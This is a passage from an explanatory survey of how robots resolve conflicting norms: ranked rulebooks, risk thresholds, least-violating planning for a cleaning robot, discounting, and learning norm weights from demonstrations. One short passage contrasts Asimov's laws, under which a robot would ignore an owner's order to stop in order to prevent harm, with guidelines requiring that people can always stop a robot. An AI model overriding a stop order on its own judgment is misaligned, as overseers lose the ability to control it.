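- b and c are unranked. b is too close to the obstacle and c leaves the lane. The only norm above these two is the one against being blocked, and b and c are equal on it.
- b and d are unranked for the same reason.

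A regulator who wrote this rulebook would rule out a and d and let the manufacturer choose between b and c. "Unranked" doesn't mean "equally good". If b were exactly as good as both c and d, then c and d would be equally good, and they are not.

If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it becomes c, d, b, a. Either ranking settles both open pairs and leaves the other four unchanged. Censi and colleagues also tried both orders in the planning software of a test car, with a clearance metric that measured how far the car came inside the safe distance. With lane keeping first, the planned path stayed in the lane but passed too close to a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, the path crossed the lane boundary.

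### Extending an order without overturning it

Censi and colleagues permit three changes to a ranking of norms: adding a priority between two unranked norms, merging norms of equal rank into one, and adding a new norm below all the existing ones. They prove that if one course of action was strictly better than another before any of these changes, it still is afterwards.

The proof is easiest to follow when the new norm is ranked lowest. If x was already better than y, then x breaks at least one of the old norms less badly than y does. That norm outranks the new one, so it outweighs anything x loses on the new one. The new norm can therefore only decide between courses of action that were equal before. Similarly, adding a priority is harmless because it can give the robot new reasons to prefer one course of action to another but removes none of the old ones.

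Merging norms allows weights to be used again. In one experiment, a car has to change lanes before an intersection, but a stationary vehicle is in the way. One norm penalises changing lanes too close to the intersection and another penalises sharp turns. Censi and colleagues ranked the two equally and added their scores, with a weight on the turning score, and the planned path changed with the weight. A rulebook can therefore rank safety above everything else and still weigh minor norms against each other at a lower rank.

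These changes allow several authorities to write a rulebook in turn. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook to which each region adds its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed the theory further in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in February 2026. In an Iowa State University article about that work, *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Slutsky describes a law that ranks avoiding harm to people or property above everything else. The law doesn't specify whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the kerb, so each manufacturer can decide.

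A new norm inserted above existing ones can override them. Suppose a regulator requires home robots to prevent injuries first and remove hazards second. If a manufacturer inserts a norm about saving battery charge between these two, the robot may leave glass on the floor that the regulator wanted it to remove. The permitted changes rule this out, but they also give the least influence to whoever adds norms last. An owner who tells the robot to stay out of the study can add this instruction only at the bottom, below all the manufacturer's preferences. To give owners more say, the regulator would have to reserve a higher place for their instructions from the start.

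### Arguments for and against ranking

Many robots instead use weights, which engineers assign to each goal, and pick the action with the best total score. According to Iowa State University, Wongpiromsarn's main objection is that this treats safety as one more thing to trade off. If the weight on efficiency is too high, a car drives aggressively. Engineers can lower that weight, but a large enough gain in efficiency will still outweigh some loss of safety. Wongpiromsarn also objects that a single total hides the trade-off, which makes it hard to find out why the robot acted as it did.

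Some engineers try to protect safety by dividing goals into hard constraints, which the robot must always satisfy, and soft ones, which it satisfies if it can. A planner built this way cannot choose between actions when all of them violate a hard constraint. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can only hit them or swerve into oncoming traffic, the planner reports that the problem has no solution, whereas a rulebook still lets the car compare the two collisions.

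Wongpiromsarn says in the same article that safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses", but a rulebook does not set such a limit. A car with a rulebook will hit a pedestrian if every alternative would violate the same norm more severely. The ranking does guarantee that the car never accepts a worse collision to do better on a lower-ranked norm such as comfort or speed.

Wongpiromsarn expects rulebooks to be especially useful after an accident, when investigators and courts can check whether the robot followed the priorities people had set for it. This is an advantage over weights. If a robot warned the person and left the floor dirty, an investigator can see from the table of scores that vacuuming would have damaged the robot and that the designer had ranked self-protection above cleaning. Anyone who disagrees knows which priority to object to. If the designer had used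 weights, the investigator could recalculate the total, but would still have to ask why the weight on self-protection was 4 rather than 3.

One serious disadvantage of a fixed ranking is that a trivial difference on a high norm outweighs any loss on the norms below it. For example, a robot that puts cleaning first would wreck its motor to pick up a single splinter. More precise metrics make this worse, because lower norms count only when plans tie exactly on the higher ones. Two driving plans will almost never have exactly the same expected collision energy, so a car that ranks collisions first and measures them precisely would ignore almost everything else.

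Uncertainty makes this much worse. Nearly everything a robot does near people carries some risk of injury, even if it's one in a billion. If the robot ranks injuries first and compares the risks exactly, it will choose whichever plan has the smallest risk, however badly that plan violates the other norms. A cleaning robot would probably stay at its dock whenever anyone is at home, since someone could trip over it while it cleans. Hardly anyone lives by such a ranking. People drive to the cinema, accepting a small risk of death for an evening's entertainment. The view that safety should never be traded for comfort is plausible for large risks but not for tiny ones.

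Another problem is that the right order depends on the context. Wongpiromsarn describes a motorway with a limit of 65 miles per hour on which most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit may cause accidents, and so may keeping up with the traffic. If the limit always ranks higher, the car will obstruct traffic on this road, but if keeping up always ranks higher, it will speed whenever other drivers do. For a home robot, not interrupting a phone call might reasonably rank above cleaning up a spill, unless the spill is spreading towards an extension lead.

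Designers can respond by splitting a norm into several and ranking each one separately. For example, a norm for spills near electrical equipment could rank above the norm against interrupting. This works, but each split makes the rulebook longer, and norms depend so much on context that designers would need many splits. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area of operation. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for a home, where every family has its own customs.

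### Thresholds for risk

A designer might try to fix the problem of trivial differences by telling the robot to ignore small ones. This can make the robot's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose it has three ways to clean a hallway:

| Plan | Risk that someone trips (per million) | Minutes until the floor is clean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 10 |

The robot ranks the risk of tripping first but ignores differences of less than 10 per million. It prefers B to A, because the risks are close enough to count as equal and B is faster. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because that difference in risk is too large to ignore, so whichever plan it picks, it prefers another one.

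Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks avoid this by applying a threshold to each plan separately, before the robot compares any of them. The method has five steps:

1. For each plan, the robot predicts how people might respond and how likely each response is. The plan can affect the responses. For example, a pedestrian may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross.
2. For each norm, the robot works out how badly the plan would break it in each case.
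3. It condenses these results into a single number with a risk measure, which can be different for each norm. This may be the average violation, the worst case, or the level that the violation will stay at or below with a probability of, say, 99.9% (the "value at risk"). It may also be the average over the worst cases beyond that level.
4. It subtracts a threshold that the designer has set for the norm, and treats any negative result as zero.
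5. It compares the plans with the ordinary rulebook rule.

If ρ is the risk and γ the threshold, the score that enters the comparison is

max(ρ − γ, 0)

With a threshold of 10 per million for tripping, plans A and B both score 0 and plan C scores 2. The robot chooses B because it's faster than A, and there is no circle. Wongpiromsarn proves that this method never produces circles.

Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. There is a 98% chance that they will all stay there. With a probability of 0.1%, somebody steps into the road whatever the car does. With a probability of 0.9%, somebody crosses if the car slows down at all, and with a probability of 1%, somebody crosses only if it brakes hard. The car has four plans:

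| Plan | Chance of a collision | Impact speed squared | Metres out of lane | Speed lost (m/s) | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | none | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep going but move over | 0 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Keeping traffic moving and passenger comfort rank below both, and neither ranks above the other. Gentle braking makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping going does, because it encourages people to cross, but it also makes the impact less severe. Its average collision score is worse, at 1.75 compared with 0.225 for keeping going, but its worst-case score is better, at 175 compared with 225.

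Each of the four plans can come out best, depending on the risk measure and the thresholds:

- If the designer accepts a collision probability of up to 0.1%, the car keeps going, since that plan breaks no other norm.
- If the designer does not accept even 0.1%, the car stops.
- If the designer also tolerates a metre's deviation from the lane, the car moves over instead of stopping.
- If the designer looks only at the worst case, and tolerates an impact at 14 metres per second but not at 15, the car brakes gently. (This assumes that a metre out of lane still counts as a violation.)

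The norms have the same order in all four cases, so a regulator who fixed only the order would settle very little about how the car behaves near pedestrians. The thresholds would need as much public scrutiny as the order. The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, which makes moving over look safer than it is. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an accident in Romania in which a Tesla swerved to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road and hit an oncoming car.

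Thresholds keep much of the appeal of ranking. The designer only has to decide how much risk of injury is acceptable, as safety regulators already do in other fields, instead of answering the strange question of how many interruptions are as bad as one injury, as weights would require. The robot can also still explain its choices. Wongpiromsarn proves that if a rejected plan scores better than the chosen one on some norm, there is always a norm of no lower rank that the rejected plan might break more badly.

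In the broken-glass case, a threshold sets how likely the person must be to walk in before the robot has to give a warning. The chance that the call ends within one time step and the person changes rooms in the next is 0.2 × 0.125, or 2.5%. If the robot ranks injuries above interruptions and has no threshold, it interrupts the call at once. With a threshold of 3%, it could wait for two steps in case the call ended. Most owners would probably want a lower threshold, since a few seconds of interruption matters much less than a cut foot.

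If every available plan exceeds the threshold, the smallest difference in risk again outweighs everything else. This is most likely to happen in an emergency, when no plan is safe. Plans that stay within every threshold all count as equally good, so a robot with generous thresholds has no reason to prefer an excellent plan to a barely acceptable one. The method is also hard to compute in general, because the existing search algorithms for rulebooks work for it only if the risk measure is the average and violations add up over time.

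### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would decide the rest. They treat the placement of human safety at the top as settled, and all other priorities between groups of rules as open to discussion.

In one of their experiments, the ranking of collisions determines which vehicle a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. It cannot stop in time. If all collisions count the same, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gives it more distance to brake and makes the impact slower. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ranks above avoiding those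 that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed but without being at fault. A manufacturer that would have to pay for the accident has an obvious interest in this ranking, while the people in both vehicles might prefer the slower collision.

The manufacturer's order also has some merit. Drivers who follow the rules can reasonably expect that other cars won't swerve into them, and a car that always minimised the impact would sometimes shift the harm onto people who had done nothing wrong. But this is a question of fairness between road users, which engineers have no special authority to answer.

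Governments have begun to publish ethical principles for robots, but may not rank them. China's Ministry of Science and Technology released guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, their five principles cover human well-being, safety and human oversight, privacy, fairness, and responsibility. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, a detailed summary on a Chinese technology site, lists the principles without ranking them. The *People's Daily* article *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* (谷, 2026) describes the guidelines as a reference for research institutions and researchers; they are not binding rules for products.

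Li Tao of Nankai University interprets the principle of "people first" as meaning that human safety prevails when it conflicts with technical efficiency (刘, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). Even if this expert's interpretation is right, it ranks only safety and efficiency. The principle on privacy limits robots to collecting the minimum data they need, but a robot that looks after an elderly person could detect falls sooner with a camera in the bathroom. Ranking safety above efficiency doesn't settle whether its designer should install one.

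The blogger karlof1 presents the Chinese guidelines as a response to the issue Asimov raised. They somewhat resemble his laws, since 谷 reports that robots must not harm human life. But Asimov ranked preventing harm above obedience, so a robot following the three laws would ignore an order to stop if stopping would let someone get hurt. The guidelines, as Global Times reports them, require that people can stop a robot at all times. If the owner mistakenly switches off the cleaning robot while it is going to warn someone about the glass, the guidelines require it to stop even though the First Law requires it to carry on.

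## Planning the course of action that violates the norms least

A ranking lets a robot compare courses of action it has been given, but a robot in a house has no such list. If it can choose among eight actions at each time step, there are more than a billion possible sequences of ten actions, and the outcome of each depends on what people in the house do. Least-violating planning searches these possibilities for the policy that violates the norms least.

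The approach began with robots in predictable surroundings, where every action has one known result. Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), Tumova and colleagues (2013) and Lahijanian and colleagues (2015) let a robot skip a time step when it checks a plan against a rule, but add a penalty for doing so. Their planners also assume that the task ends. Kasenberg and Scheutz adapted the idea to surroundings where chance affects the results of actions and to norms that apply indefinitely.

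### Suspending a norm at a price

The designer first gives each norm a weight. For the cleaning robot, the weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for human safety. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. It turns each norm's LTL formula into an automaton, as in the test for conflicts. The automaton for G roomsClean needs only two states, "kept so far" and "broken". A single time step with a dirty floor moves it to "broken", and it can never leave.
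2. It lets the robot suspend any norm for one time step. The automaton of a suspended norm ignores that step and stays in the state it was in, and the robot pays the norm's weight.
3. It combines the automata with the Markov decision process. At each step, the robot now chooses a physical action and also decides, for every norm, whether to keep or suspend it.
4. It looks for groups of states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying every automaton, and avoids actions that do not lead to one. This matters for norms about the long run, such as returning to the dock again and again.
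5. It finds the policy with the lowest expected violation cost.

The violation cost of a course of action is

Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where γ is the discount factor, a number below one that makes later violations count for less. To find the cheapest policy, the algorithm uses value iteration, a standard method for Markov decision processes. It starts with a guess V(s) for the cost of continuing from each state s and repeatedly replaces the guess with

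V(s) = the minimum over all choices a of [c(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

Here c(s, a) is the weight of the norms the robot breaks now, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. For most states, the first guess is the highest possible total weight, reached by breaking every norm forever. With these four weights and a discount factor of 0.99, that is 4,020,600. The guesses then approach the true totals, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total in each state. If several actions tie for the lowest total, a second program can choose among them to pursue other goals, such as saving time.

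The robot does this planning once, before it starts work. While working, it also revises its record of which norms it suspended in the past. Suppose a norm requires it to come eventually whenever a resident calls, and it gets stuck on the way. It can then treat the norm as having been suspended at the step when the resident called. It counts the norm's weight once and no longer has a duty that it can never fulfil.

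### The cleaning robot's decisions

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the algorithm on a simulation of the cleaning robot. In the simplest case, the robot has only the cleaning norm, and a person makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each step. The robot cannot keep the floor clean all the time because it also has to recharge. It therefore suspends the norm for short periods at the dock, which violates the norm less than running its battery flat and never cleaning again.

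In the other cases, it has to choose between norms:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle that would damage the robot | Waits for it to dry | 2.97 | Vacuum it up | 200 |
| Broken glass, no way to warn the person | Vacuums it up | 200 | Leave it for one step | 5,001 |
| Broken glass, person on the phone | Warns the person and leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it up | 200 |

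The puddle takes three time steps to dry, so the penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97. Meanwhile the robot goes to the other room and cleans up any mess it finds there.

If the robot cannot warn the person about the glass, there is a 0.125 probability that the person will walk in during the next step and get hurt. Leaving the glass for that step therefore has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot accepts the damage instead.

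If the robot can give a warning, it interrupts the call one step later with probability 0.8, for an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The floor then stays dirty forever, which adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is lower than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

### What the discount factor decides

Discounting has a technical purpose here. Without it, every violation that never ends would have an infinite cost, and the robot could not compare two policies that both involve one. But the discount factor also affects what the robot does. Kasenberg and Scheutz give results only for 0.99. If one puts 0.995 into their formula instead, a calculation that is not in their paper, warning the person and leaving the glass costs

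5 × 0.995 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.995) = 3.98 + 200 = 203.98

Vacuuming still costs 200, so the robot now damages itself to clean the floor. The switch comes at a discount factor of about 0.9949.

The two calculations use the same norms, weights and situation, and differ only in the discount factor. A permanently dirty floor counts as much as 100 dirty steps in the first and 200 in the second. Whether a floor that stays dirty forever is worse than a damaged robot is a question about values, and the owner might well have a view on it. But someone who approved the four weights would not know that the answer also depends on the discount factor, which engineers include to keep a sum finite.

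Discounting also gives the robot a reason to delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing the damage by one step reduces its penalty from 200 to 198, while leaving the floor dirty for another step adds a penalty of only 1. As long as nobody can get hurt, the robot does better at every step by postponing the vacuuming, so it never vacuums.

The length of a time step can also change what the robot does. Suppose an engineer halves each step to make the simulation more precise, and changes the discount factor to √0.99 (about 0.99499) so that costs still shrink at the same rate per minute. The dirty floor now lasts for twice as many steps and costs 199.5. If the damage still counts only once, warning the person costs about 203.5, so the robot vacuums instead. To prevent this, the engineer would also have to halve the weight on cleaning.

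Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and consider two alternatives. The robot could plan only up to a fixed time, but this is short-sighted in a similar way. It could also minimise the average weighted violation per time step over an unlimited future, but then temporary violations would not count at all. In the phone case, it would vacuum however high the weight on damage was, because one damaging step, like a single injury, averages out to zero, while a permanently dirty floor does not.

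### When weights act like a ranking

A fixed ranking can also decide the phone example. If the norms are ranked by weight (human safety, self-protection, not interrupting, cleaning), the robot warns the person. If cleaning ranks above self-protection, the robot vacuums. The discount factor changes neither result, because using a ranking doesn't involve adding up dirty steps and comparing the total with damage.

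However, the ranking is more sensitive to small risks. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the person mishears the warning and gets hurt, a ranking that compares risks exactly now puts vacuuming first, because vacuuming removes the glass. With weights, the same risk adds only 0.04 to the penalty for warning. The robot still warns the person unless the chance of an injury is above about 0.24%, which is (200 − 103.96)/40,000.

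Weights can imitate a ranking under certain conditions. Number the norms from the highest down, and suppose that course of action x ranks above y. Let k be the first norm on which they differ. On that norm, x is better by at least δₖ, the smallest difference possible. On each lower norm i, x may be worse, but by no more than Dᵢ, the largest difference possible. So the cost of y exceeds the cost of x by at least

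wₖδₖ − Σ wᵢDᵢ, summed over all i > k

The weights always match the ranking if this is positive for every norm k. The smallest possible violation of a norm must therefore carry a larger penalty than the worst possible violations of all lower-ranked norms together. If the condition fails and the robot has two options that differ by exactly these amounts, the higher-ranked option no longer has the smaller total penalty.

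For the cleaning robot, let the smallest difference be one certain violation at the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest is a violation at every step forever, which counts as 100. Human safety passes, since 40,000 is more than 100 × (200 + 5 + 1) = 20,600. Cleaning passes too, because no norm ranks below it. Self-protection and not interrupting fail. For example, an interruption counts as 5 and a permanently dirty floor as 100, so the robot would interrupt a call to avoid six steps of dirt. With a factor of 0.995, the lower norms could add up to 41,200 and even human safety would no longer be guaranteed priority, although in practice the robot would run out of health long before the total got that high.

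The smallest whole-number weights that pass for all four norms are 1, 101, 10,201 and 1,030,301, each 101 times the one before. With twenty norms, the top weight would have 39 digits. Computers usually store such numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding would drop the lowest norms from the total.

When outcomes are uncertain, no fixed set of weights can always respect the ranking, because the difference in injury risk between two plans can be arbitrarily small. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, a 0.5% chance of an injury now counts as 200, the same as certain damage to the robot. Discounting has a similar effect: an injury that is certain to happen 528 steps from now counts slightly less than damage to the robot now. Many people would accept the first trade-off, but the second is much harder to defend.

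### Limits of the original algorithm

The algorithm slows rapidly as norms are added. For every physical action, the robot has 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend when there are four norms, and 1,024 when there are ten. The number of states also grows because each state must record the condition of every automaton. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the robot consider only the norms likely to matter in its situation, but they leave the method for choosing those norms to future work.

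The robot also has to know the probability of everything that might happen, such as the 0.125 chance that the person changes rooms, and it has to see the state of the house correctly. Real robots rarely have either kind of knowledge.

A third limit is that the algorithm measures how bad a violation is by how long it lasts. One crumb on the floor counts as much per step as a floor covered in mud. A resident's call that goes unanswered all night counts as one suspended step. Damage to the robot counts only in the step when it happens, although the lost health never comes back. The wording of a formula can therefore matter as much as its weight. If the damage counted for as long as it lasted, vacuuming up the glass would count for 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000, and the robot would warn the person with either discount factor.

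### Measuring severity and giving up norms in order

In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) measure how severe a violation is as well as how long it lasts. They score the violation of each rule from 0 to 1 at every moment, then combine these scores into one for each road user involved and a total for the whole drive. The designer decides how to combine them, for example by taking the worst score or adding the scores up over time.

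Their method also accounts for the physics of a moving car, which earlier planners had ignored or greatly simplified. It sorts the rules into priority classes and first looks for a way to drive that satisfies them all. If there is none, it drops the lowest class and tries again. If that fails, it drops only the second-lowest class, then both, and then tries combinations that include the third. With three classes, this takes at most eight attempts. The number doubles with each added class, but several rules can share a class. The car's limits on acceleration and steering apply in every attempt.

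For each attempt, the program repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to determine how to steer and accelerate next. It expresses the rules as control barrier functions, which are conditions on the controls that keep a quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, from falling below a limit. These functions require distances that change smoothly, but the distance between two rectangular cars does not change smoothly, because the closest points jump between corners and edges. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each car with overlapping disks and measure the distances between the disks. Each problem usually took less than a hundredth of a second to solve.

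In one example, avoiding collisions ranks first, staying in the lane and obeying the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last. The first of three possible paths causes a collision, so it ranks below the other two. Their worst scores on the lane and speed norms are 0.35 and 0.4, so the method chooses the path with the lower score. If those scores had been equal, the method would have treated the two paths as equally good, even if one was much less comfortable. Under a strict ranking, their comfort would have decided between them.

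The method still uses weights. Once the program has given up a class of rules, it minimises a weighted sum of the remaining violations, the effort of steering and accelerating, and the deviation from the middle of the lane. The order of the classes determines which rules the car may break, but how far it breaks them depends partly on the weight given to smoother driving.

Xiao and colleagues also use the method to judge drives after the fact. A drive passes if it broke no rules or if the program cannot find a better drive. This is fairer than failing every car that broke a rule, since sometimes no car could have obeyed every rule. But a drive fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, so they suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

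### Searching large maps

If a rulebook leaves some norms unranked, there may be no single best route. On a large map, the number of routes that no other route beats can grow exponentially, and finding them all may take far too long. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents RA\*pex, a program that searches for a smaller set to represent them. It groups routes that lead to the same place with similar violations and keeps one from each group.

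The designer sets a tolerance ε for each norm, such as 10%. Route x can then stand in for route y if, for every norm j with

rⱼ(x) > (1 + εⱼ) rⱼ(y)

there is a higher-ranked norm i with

rᵢ(x) < (1 + εᵢ) rᵢ(y)

where r is the violation score. In words, if x is worse than y by more than the tolerance on some norm, x must score below y's score plus the tolerance on a higher one. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues prove that for every possible route, the program returns at least one that can stand in for it.

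RA\*pex was tested on a road map with 321,270 locations and four norms, one of which ranked above the other three. With no tolerance, it solved all but the three largest problems within the five-minute limit, while an existing exact method solved none. It took under five seconds when it had to explore no more than 100,000 partial routes. On random graphs with a tolerance of 1%, it was up to 16 times as fast as an approximate version of the older method. These tests measured only speed. The top-ranked norm on the road map was a random 0 or 1 for each stretch of road, so the results don't show whether a driver would find the routes sensible.

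The guarantee is also limited, because a route can stand in for one that beats it on every norm. Suppose the tolerance is 10% and route x is 5% worse than route y on the top norm. Because x is within the tolerance, the definition lets it be worse than y by any amount on the lower norms. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered a stricter definition that required a clear improvement on the higher norm, but they rejected it because its comparisons are not transitive, and the search relies on transitivity. This problem disappears when y fully complies with the top norm, because y's violation score is then zero and so is the 10% tolerance. If injuries rank first, a route that injures someone can therefore never stand in for one that injures nobody.

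### Planning with a simulator

*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a planner that can be used when designers do not know the exact probabilities but have a simulator. The planner needs only the simulator's estimate of how risky a plan is for each norm. It applies the thresholds of risk-aware rulebooks, so any risk below a norm's threshold counts as zero.

The planner divides the range of possible plans into boxes and tests the plan at the centre of each. It assumes that a small change in a plan can change the risk only by a limited amount, so each test bounds the risk everywhere in its box. The planner discards boxes that cannot contain the best plan, splits the others and tests again. Engineers can stop it at any time, and it returns the best plan found so far and a bound, for each norm, on how much improvement it may have missed.

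In a simulated test, a car merges between two others on a motorway. Avoiding collisions ranks first, followed by not making the car behind brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The simulator runs 200 variations in which the other drivers react promptly, late, weakly or not at all. The planner averages the worst 5% of cases for collisions and the worst 10% for braking and gaps. The initial plan exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 metres per second squared and the comfort threshold by 0.6. After about 50 milliseconds, the planner had a plan that met the first three thresholds and exceeded the comfort threshold by 0.40.

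The 50 milliseconds do not include the roughly 370 requests to the simulator, which could take much longer. Wongpiromsarn notes that engineers usually replace the simulator with a neural network, but the guarantee does not yet cover the network's errors. The guarantee also depends on how fast the risk can change from one plan to the next, which in the motorway test was estimated from samples, with a safety margin added.

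Whether a plan counts as satisfying a norm again depends largely on the threshold. The threshold for the three-second rule allows an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so a plan can count as satisfying the rule even when the gap in those cases averages only about one second.

### Planning on mistaken beliefs

A robot can also be wrong about the facts that determine which norms apply. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, compare the violations a robot expects, given its beliefs, with those it actually commits. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) In their example, an emergency vehicle is coming up behind a self-driving car. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right to let it pass. Another, with weight 2, forbids this if there is a cyclist on the right. The costs are:

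| | Cyclist on the right | No cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 2 | 0 |
| Stay in place | 1 | 1 |

The car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's approach, it assumes the worst case its beliefs allow, so it stays in place. If there is no cyclist, it has blocked the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two counts always agree under two main conditions. The norms must depend on what the robot believes rather than on the facts, and the robot's beliefs must be true. For example, the second norm becomes "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist", and the first applies only if the car can rule one out. Staying in place then breaks no norm. The robot can find its best decision by translating the problem into weighted MaxSAT, a standard computer science problem for which good software exists. They have not yet implemented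 or tested the method.

The agreement comes partly from rewriting the norms. The emergency vehicle is still stuck behind the car, but this no longer counts as a violation. The rewritten norms are reasonable for judging whether the car is to blame, since it did what it could with the information it had, but they are a poor measure of harm. A manufacturer that counted only violations of these norms would have no reason to install a better camera.

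A planner that assumes the worst also ignores how likely it is. The car would stay in place even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million. A planner that minimised the expected cost, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's does, would move right whenever the chance was below 50%, which seems far too risky. With a weight of 200 on the cyclist norm, it would move right only if the chance was below 0.5%.

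Neither approach protects against confident mistakes. Suppose the cleaning robot mistakes the broken glass for a puddle. It expects the puddle to dry in three steps, with a penalty of 2.97, so it goes to clean the other room. In fact, the first step alone carries a penalty of 5,001, because the person may walk in and cut their foot. A worst-case planner would make the same mistake, since it considers only possibilities the robot has not ruled out, and this robot has ruled out glass.

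## Learning how much each norm counts

The cleaning robot's weights of 1, 5, 200 and 40,000 lead to sensible choices, but nobody derived them from anything. If the weight for damage were 90 instead of 200, the robot would vacuum up the glass instead of warning the person on the phone, and a designer could defend 90 just as well. Owners would also struggle to check these weights, since few people have an opinion on how many time steps of dirty floor are as bad as a damaged motor.

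People usually know what they would do about a particular mess, so a robot could infer the weights from their choices. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, gives two more reasons for learning. People may have too many norms to program in advance, and norms differ between cultures and change over time.

The data can take several forms. In a demonstration, someone does the task or steers the robot through it. In a comparison, someone picks the better of two possible behaviours. A correction combines the two, because an owner who stops the robot and sends it another way shows it what to do and rejects what it was doing.

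### Working backwards from behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, run their planner in reverse. The inverse algorithm starts with the norms and a record of what somebody did, and looks for the weights whose least-violating policy comes closest to that record. Only the ratios between weights affect behaviour, so the algorithm makes them add up to one. It then works as follows:

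1. It summarises the demonstrator's behaviour as a policy. Any action the demonstrator ever took in a state counts as permissible there, and all permissible actions in a state get the same probability.
2. It guesses the weights and computes the expected violation cost of each action.
3. It converts these costs into a second policy, which shows how someone with those weights would probably act.
4. It measures how far apart the two policies are.
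5. It adjusts the weights to bring them closer together, and repeats from step 2.

The policy in step 3 is called a Boltzmann policy. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

exp(−β × expected violation cost of a in s)

so cheap actions are likely and expensive ones unlikely. The larger β is, the more the policy concentrates on the cheapest action. The algorithm doesn't use the planner's own policy here because that policy jumps abruptly from one action to another as the weights change, which gives no hint about the direction in which to adjust them. The Boltzmann policy changes smoothly.

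Step 4 uses relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P is the demonstrator's policy in a state and Q the Boltzmann policy, it is

Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over all actions a

This value is zero if the two agree, and large if the demonstrator does things that the guessed weights make very unlikely. The algorithm adds it up over the states the demonstrator passes through, discounting later ones.

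To adjust the weights in step 5, the algorithm compares each norm's expected violations after the demonstrator's actions with those after the Boltzmann policy's actions. If the demonstrator interrupts phone calls more than the current weights predict, the algorithm lowers the weight on not interrupting a little, and it raises the weight if the demonstrator interrupts less. This adjustment is only approximate because it ignores how new weights change what the policy does later, but Kasenberg and Scheutz found that it works well in practice.

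They tested the algorithm on a grid of three by three cells. An agent starts in the bottom-left cell. One norm requires it to be in the top-left cell at all times, and another prohibits it from ever being in the cell between the two. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions, so even a detour carries some risk of ending up in the bad cell. The agent's behaviour depends on the ratio of the two weights:

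| What the agent does | Weight on the bad cell ÷ weight on the good cell | True ratio in the test | Recovered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes around it through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Goes around it along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Gives up on the good cell | above 14 | 15.7 | no weight on the good cell |

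The planner generated ten demonstrations of ten steps for each row. Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the algorithm two false norms, which required the opposite of the real ones. In the first three rows, the algorithm gave the false norms almost no weight, and the weights it recovered produced exactly the demonstrator's policy, even in cells the demonstrator had never visited.

In the last row, the algorithm gave a weight of 0.066 to the false norm against entering the good cell, and the resulting policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their β of 150 was too low. The demonstrations may also have contributed to the error, since an agent that avoids the good cell because the journey is too risky behaves much like one that has a norm against going there.

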